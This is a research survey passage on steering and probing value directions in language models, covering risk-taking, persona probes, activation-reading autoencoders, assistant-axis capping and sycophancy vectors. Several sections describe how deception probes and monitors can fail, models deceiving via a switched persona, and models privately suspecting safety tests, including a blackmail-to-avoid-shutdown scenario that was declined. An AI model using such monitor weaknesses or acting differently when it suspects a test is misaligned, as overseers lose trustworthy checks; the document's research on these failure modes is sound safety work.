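A lasting attitude to risk should affect both how a model describes itself and how it plays a game of chance. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by steering Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B with directions from nine extraction methods. One behavioural task measured how many cards a model would turn over, and another measured how many times it would pump up a balloon, when going further risked a loss. Two questionnaires measured how the models described themselves. One covered general personality and was scored using a profile typical of risk-takers, and the other directly covered risky activities.

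The nine methods fall into four families according to where their examples come from. For each direction, the researchers steered towards and away from risk and took the difference between the outcomes. They divided this difference by its standard deviation across random directions, and counted an effect as real if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. The table gives the median effects.

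| Source of the direction | Methods | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions from descriptions of people, including the personality profiles, had effects on self-report that passed the threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. Its effects on behaviour passed the threshold in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task, even when the steering was stronger. Steering with directions from the model's own choices always had effects on behaviour that passed the threshold, but its effects on self-report were weak and inconsistent.

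Task instructions seem to affect both. But one instruction told the model to flip as many cards as possible, and a direction built from it might only mean "choose a large number". The researchers built 12 directions for shortcuts of this kind and projected them out of the steering vectors. The vectors built from task instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for those built from the model's own choices.

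These results are hard to reconcile with a single direction d for the model's attitude to risk. If d controlled both outcomes, a steering vector v could affect them only through its component along d:

change in behaviour = p (v · d)

change in self-report = q (v · d)

The ratio between the two changes would then be p/q for every steering vector. In the table, it is about 23 for the model's own choices and 0.045 for personality profiles, which differ by a factor of roughly 500. That factor is unreliable because the smallest effects are within the noise and steering is only approximately linear, but no plausible error would make the two ratios equal.

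The directions that change a model's behaviour are also nearly perpendicular to those that change its self-reports. Projecting one group out of the other left 92% to 102% of the original effects. These comparisons were within each layer, so the rotation of risk directions with depth does not explain the separation.

Two directions, one for behaviour and one for self-report, would not be enough either, because a direction built from a model's choices in one task kept only 7% of its effect in the other. It may not represent an attitude to risk at all. These directions come from comparing game boards on which the model would turn over many cards with boards on which it would turn over few. Even a cautious player turns over more cards when the odds are good, so the direction could partly represent favourable odds.

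Among the self-report directions, those from descriptions of risk-takers kept an average of 72% of their effect when the researchers projected out one other self-report family, but only 7% when they projected out the other families together. Several overlapping directions therefore contribute to what the model reports.

When the researchers combined a direction that changes behaviour with the reverse of one that changes self-report, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model can thus describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, which makes its self-description a poor check on its behaviour.

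These experiments steered the models but did not test whether scores along the directions predict anything, so a high score on a self-report direction might still correlate with risky choices. They also tested only fairly small models making single decisions in games. The split is not unique to models, because people's willingness to take risks also varies between areas of life and is only partly explained by a general tendency.

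### Monitoring a model in another role

Developers would like to use probes to monitor models for deception and harmful preferences. They usually fit these probes on the default assistant, but the dangerous behaviour might come from another persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that Gemma's preference vector reversed its ranking of harmful and benign tasks in one test with an evil persona, and warns that deception probes could fail in the same way. It also cites evidence that directions for features such as factuality reorganise during a conversation to suit the role a model is playing.

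The examples used to fit a probe can make its meaning ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The truth and the prescribed answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUC of A for the truth must have an AUC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

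Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered rivals falsely every time. A probe fitted on conversations with allies then had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival conversations, which means its readings were almost perfectly reversed. The truth was still readable from the same activations, because a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a developer may not have. The prompt also stated the true bit, so the second probe may only have read a retained copy of it, and its success doesn't show that the model used the truth. The reversal did not occur in two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer every time. The ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models.

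We can't tell from good results on the default assistant which probe will keep working. On one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a probe refitted for that prompt and a probe carried over from a reference prompt both classified new ally conversations perfectly. On rival conversations, the refitted probe had an AUC for the truth of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had an AUC of 0.986.

A value probe fitted on the default assistant might track whether a task is harmless or whether the assistant would choose it. The assistant mostly prefers harmless tasks, so its data can't fully separate the two. They differ under a malicious persona, which would choose some harmful tasks. Including personas with different preferences in the fitting data would help separate them, provided that the labels are based on the property the probe should track.

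Another possible remedy is to fit probes on a few persona components instead of the full activations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that this helps probes for deception and sycophancy transfer between datasets. However, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points out that a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant persona, which gives a false answer without lying. A monitor that looks for dishonest personas might miss this.

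### Reading activations as English text

All these methods require the researcher to decide what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training one copy of a model to describe an activation h in English and another to reconstruct h from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ. The share of variance explained is

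1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. For three Claude models it reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal things that do not appear in a model's output. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its output did not mention any suspicion of a test, but the description of its activations referred to the scenario as "constructed". In ten of 16 evaluations, the researchers found signs of such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, none of the model's output mentioned it. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions.

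This matters for reading values, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. But a description that allows good reconstruction can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. Suppose a model had only two activations, one for approval and one for disapproval. If the first copy always wrote "rain" for approval and "snow" for disapproval, the second could reconstruct both perfectly, but the descriptions would be useless to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage such codes by first training the copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising departures from that style. Rewording the descriptions made the reconstruction little worse, so their system does not seem to rely on a hidden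 code.

False details are a more serious problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed specific claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the reconstruction depended on them. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of the prominent specific claims. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise relying on general themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens.

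Here too, it takes an intervention to provide evidence that the model uses what a description reports. The researchers gave Claude a prompt that asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones, then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations. Steering with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions made Claude choose odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but note that a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output would respond to the steering in the same way.

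There is less evidence that the descriptions reveal a model's dispositions, meaning what it would do in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B questions with a misleading hint and tested whether the descriptions showed that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and better designs did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

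The descriptions do better at revealing information that is in the activations but that the model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B guessed the native language of an essay's author more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. However, the best layer to read varied. Although the autoencoder was trained on layer 24, its descriptions identified a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing therefore built a version that reads 28 layers at once, which performed about as well as the original or better on most tests.

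The Jacobian lens is a linear way to read activations without choosing a concept first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic calculated how a small change in the activation at each layer affects the words a model is likely to produce then or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary at every layer, so a token's direction can change from layer to layer. When an assistant-trained model played a character other than Claude, the lens showed "fictional" among the words the model was likely to produce. A reading like this could warn a monitor that the values the model expresses may belong to a role. However, the method mostly covers concepts that fit in a single token, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

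Neither method shows how many directions it takes to encode a value. An English description of an activation may mention that the model disapproves of a request, but it doesn't describe the geometry of that disapproval. Researchers can use the description to find a value worth testing, then build a direction for that value and measure what the direction predicts and controls.

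## What happens when a model's values are edited along these directions?

Researchers edit a value direction d in three ways. They add a multiple of it to the activation h, they remove h's projection onto it, or they hold that projection within a range. An edit that holds the score at or above a lower limit τ uses this formula:

h′ = h − min(d · h − τ, 0) d

If the score d · h is at least τ, the minimum is 0, so nothing changes. If the score is lower, the formula adds just enough of d to raise it to τ. Replacing min with max caps the score at τ instead. The table shows each edit applied to two activations, with d = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

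| Edit | Formula | h = (2, 1, 5), score 2 | h = (5, 5, 5), score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, α = 2 | h′ = h + αd | (3.2, 2.6, 5), score 4 | (6.2, 6.6, 5), score 9 |
| Removing the projection | h′ = h − (d · h)d | (0.8, −0.6, 5), score 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 5), score 0 |
| Lower limit, τ = 4 | h′ = h − min(d · h − τ, 0)d | (3.2, 2.6, 5), score 4 | (5, 5, 5), score 7 |

Adding a multiple of d shifts both activations by the same amount, even though the second already had a high score. Removing the component along d makes them identical, because they differed only in that component. Setting a lower limit on the score changes only the first activation, so this edit interferes least with a model whose scores are usually above the limit.

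### Choosing the layer

Each of these edits needs a direction that fits the layer where it is applied. Suppose a value's directions at layers 10 and 20 have a cosine of 0.3. Adding 10 units of the layer-10 direction at layer 20 raises the score on the layer-20 direction by only 3. The remaining component, about 9.5 units long, is perpendicular to the layer-20 direction and may affect something else. Removing the layer-10 direction at layer 20 weakens a signal along the layer-20 direction by only 9%. Typical scores also change with depth, so any limit on the score has to be set separately for each layer.

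An edit may not work even where a direction is stable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that preference vectors in Gemma-3-27B are similar across layers from about layer 26 onward, with cosines of at least 0.5 between them. Vectors from early layers are nearly perpendicular to these later ones. Steering at the task tokens works at layers 17 to 26, mostly before the direction becomes stable.

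Edits at later layers may come after the model has chosen. When the researchers pasted activations from the end of one prompt into another, the model's choice flipped more than half the time at layers 28 to 34 but almost never at layer 35. A probe could still read preferences well beyond that layer, but the rest of the model apparently no longer used them.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) added a little of each Big Five personality trait's direction at each layer and picked the layer where this changed the next-token probabilities most. They combined this layer with a second one chosen for each prompt. In Llama-3-8B, a trait's score differed by an average of 2.64 points on a five-point scale between steering up and steering down. Steering at either layer alone had a weaker effect.

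The edits changed Llama's accuracy on MMLU modestly, by between −2.2 and +0.5 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, the changes ranged from −6 to +2 points. The paper reports using 500 ARC questions, but every score is an even whole-number percentage, as it would be with 50. If there were 50, the largest drop would be only three questions.

### Keeping a model near its default character

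The clearest beneficial edit is activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* uses to keep activations from becoming less assistant-like than a set minimum. The paper computes the axis separately at each layer and applies the minimum at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and at layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Capping had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once, perhaps because later layers can otherwise make the activations less assistant-like again.

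To test capping, the researchers used 1,100 prompts, each with an instruction to play a harmful character followed by a question. Without capping, 65% to 89% of replies were harmful, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in relative terms, which would leave roughly 26% to 36% of replies harmful. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

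Capping did not reduce overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and used these same benchmarks to choose the best one. New tests might show a smaller benefit or some loss of performance.

The limit was the 25th percentile of scores across a large set of default and role-played answers, which is close to the default assistant's average. A fair share of ordinary replies therefore probably fall below it, and capping would change them too, if only slightly. Anthropic describes capping as leaving most behaviour untouched.

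In conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed in their usual range when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next score, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the score had moved since the previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on earlier drift, and a practical question can bring the model back.

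In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening an AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Given the same user messages with capping applied, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour, and Llama identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. These are only two cases, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies instead of sending the same messages.

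Fifteen turns may also be too few to show how models drift during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that many drifted from their assistant persona, some almost immediately and others after tens of steps. Capping might be useful in such sessions, but the evidence for it comes from two open models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning mode switched off.

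A limit set in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. The other languages' axes had cosines with the English axis ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, compared with 0.97 between two separate English versions. In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average score was below the English limit, so capping would change its ordinary activations. Yoo and colleagues did not apply the cap, so it is unclear whether this change would help or harm.

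The differences in direction mattered less for steering. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant reduced the share of replies that gave harmful assistance from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting. Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points.

### Isolating one value

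Editing one value can change others because their directions overlap. If u and v are unit vectors for two values, adding αu changes the score along v by α(u · v), which is α times their cosine. At a cosine of 0.81, which Schwartz's circle predicts for caring and protecting nature, adding 5 units of caring raises the score for protecting nature by about 4. Abootorabi and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour, where steering favoured compatible values over opposed ones. Steering a model's preferences can also weaken its safeguards.

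In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this overlap for 21 workplace values, such as innovation, integrity and confidentiality. The usual method compares responses that follow all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violate them all. This method uses the same responses for several values, so the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94 and mostly represented compliance in general.

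VIAS changes one value at a time. For each workplace scenario, the model answers once with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and once with a prompt that leaves out the target value V. The vector for V is the average difference between the two activations:

d_V = average over scenarios of (a_full − a_without V)

Mittal and colleagues kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first answer complied with V and the second did not. Both answers also had to comply with at least half of the other values.

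The new vectors overlapped much less, with the average absolute cosine falling to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. Some of this drop may be noise, since only 384 pairs, or about 18 per value, passed the checks for Qwen.

The table shows how often the models complied with every relevant value in 800 new scenarios.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
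|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| VIAS vector | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| Prompt and usual vector | 67.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Prompt and VIAS vector | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

Combining the prompt with VIAS worked best in all three models, but the gains over the prompt alone were not statistically significant for Qwen or Mistral. The large gain for Phi depended on steering at layer 16 and disappeared at layer 27, the best layer for a probe.

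The vector in the table is a single average over the pairs for all 21 values, so these gains do not show that VIAS can control values separately. Using only the directions relevant to each scenario worked no better.

To test whether each value could be controlled separately, Mittal and colleagues steered towards one value at a time. They divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio well above 1 would mean that steering mainly affected its target. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi, so compliance with the target value fell on average in Qwen and Mistral. As with refusal, vectors that are nearly perpendicular at one layer can still interact in later layers.

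### Different directions with the same effect

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors built without data about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, can reduce it as much as a vector built for that purpose. The purpose-built vector came from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers. The others, for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge, came from the role library published with *The Assistant Axis*.

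The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured how much steering reduced the log-odds of choosing the answer that agreed with the user. The random vectors in the table had the same norm as the role vectors.

| Steering vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | 0.88 | 1.97 |
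| Skeptic | 0.71 | 1.82 |
| Devil's advocate | 0.52 | 2.27 |
| Judge | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| Random, average of ten | 0.15 | 0.76 |

On average, the role vectors had 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because the effects of random vectors on Qwen varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations above the random vectors' average. Part of the effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

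The cosine between each role vector and the purpose-built one was below 0.17 in absolute value. If sycophancy depended only on the purpose-built direction, a role vector of the same length could have at most 17% of the purpose-built vector's effect. On Gemma, each role vector had at least 59% of that effect. The small overlap on Gemma was towards *more* sycophancy, so it cannot explain the reduction.

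Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean sycophancy has several separate mechanisms. The vectors could be different ways of changing one weighted sum, as in the toy model of politeness, in which case none of them would be *the* sycophancy direction.

A role's name is also a poor guide to what its vector does. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but the researchers had to steer towards the role on Gemma and away from it on Qwen. Vectors for conformist roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy.

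Gemma's preference vector is not unique either, since removing it hardly affects the model's choices. Refitting it without one of its five sources of tasks produced a vector whose cosine with the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, depending on the source left out. The evidence supports calling it a preference direction, but doesn't show that Gemma stores its preferences in that direction alone.

### A judgment or an answer letter?

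A steering vector might change which letter a model prefers without changing its judgment. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters.

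Suppose a vector pushes the model from "taboo" towards "expected", and A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. The vector should favour A if it controls the judgment, but still favour C if it controls the answer letter.

The table gives the average shift in log-probability towards the original letter and towards the original meaning, adjusted for the effect of random vectors.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards the letter | Shift towards the meaning |
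|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Most of the vectors' apparent effect on moral judgments in the original test followed the letters labeling the options. A larger experiment also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers. The effect carried over from C to Z and 3, though more weakly, and it did not depend mainly on the option's position in the list. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in this experiment because the effect followed the option's meaning more than its letter.

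To find the source of the effect, Gao and colleagues identified up to 16 dimensions in which small changes most affected the choice of letter. The part of each vector in those dimensions made up only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, on average, but produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The rest produced just 1.0%.

Halfway through the models, the vectors followed the answer's meaning slightly more than its letter, but at three-quarters of the depth they clearly followed the letter. Vectors built from activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, had almost no letter effect.

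The result does not hold for every dataset. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the vectors matched the meaning of an answer more than its letter under all five reassignments. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on Social Chemistry 101 but at later layers on NormBank, so the difference may come from the layer and not the dataset.

An edit can also affect multiple-choice answers and open-ended replies differently. On two Llama-2 models, a published sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in open-ended replies but not in the multiple-choice test. A vector meant to increase refusal strongly affected multiple-choice answers but not open-ended replies.

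A bias toward one option letter probably doesn't explain the preference results on Gemma, because the researchers steered at the tokens describing each task and tested every pair in both orders. Kelkar and colleagues also presented their answers in both orders, so a vector that only favoured A would have increased agreement in one order and reduced it in the other.

### New settings and lasting change

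A run-time edit does not change the model's weights, so once the edit stops, the model chooses as it did before, apart from any influence of text it wrote during the edit. For example, adding the preference vector to a cheese recipe can make Gemma pick that recipe, but it does not make Gemma more likely to pick cheese recipes in the next conversation if the vector is no longer added.

There is some evidence that an edit, while active, can change choices outside the setting where researchers built it. The preference vector from Gemma's default assistant controlled the choices of six other personas. Researchers set the limits for activation capping using answers to general questions, and capping then reduced harmful replies to a separate set of role-play prompts. But steering that makes a model describe itself as more cautious may leave its behaviour unchanged, since self-report and behaviour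 can have separate directions.

Developers would have to change a model's weights to change what it would choose without continued intervention. *The Assistant Axis* mentions steering during training as one possible way to stabilise a model's character, but leaves it to future work. A fair test would be to switch off all steering after training, then give the model unfamiliar tasks that require it to act on the value as well as describe it.
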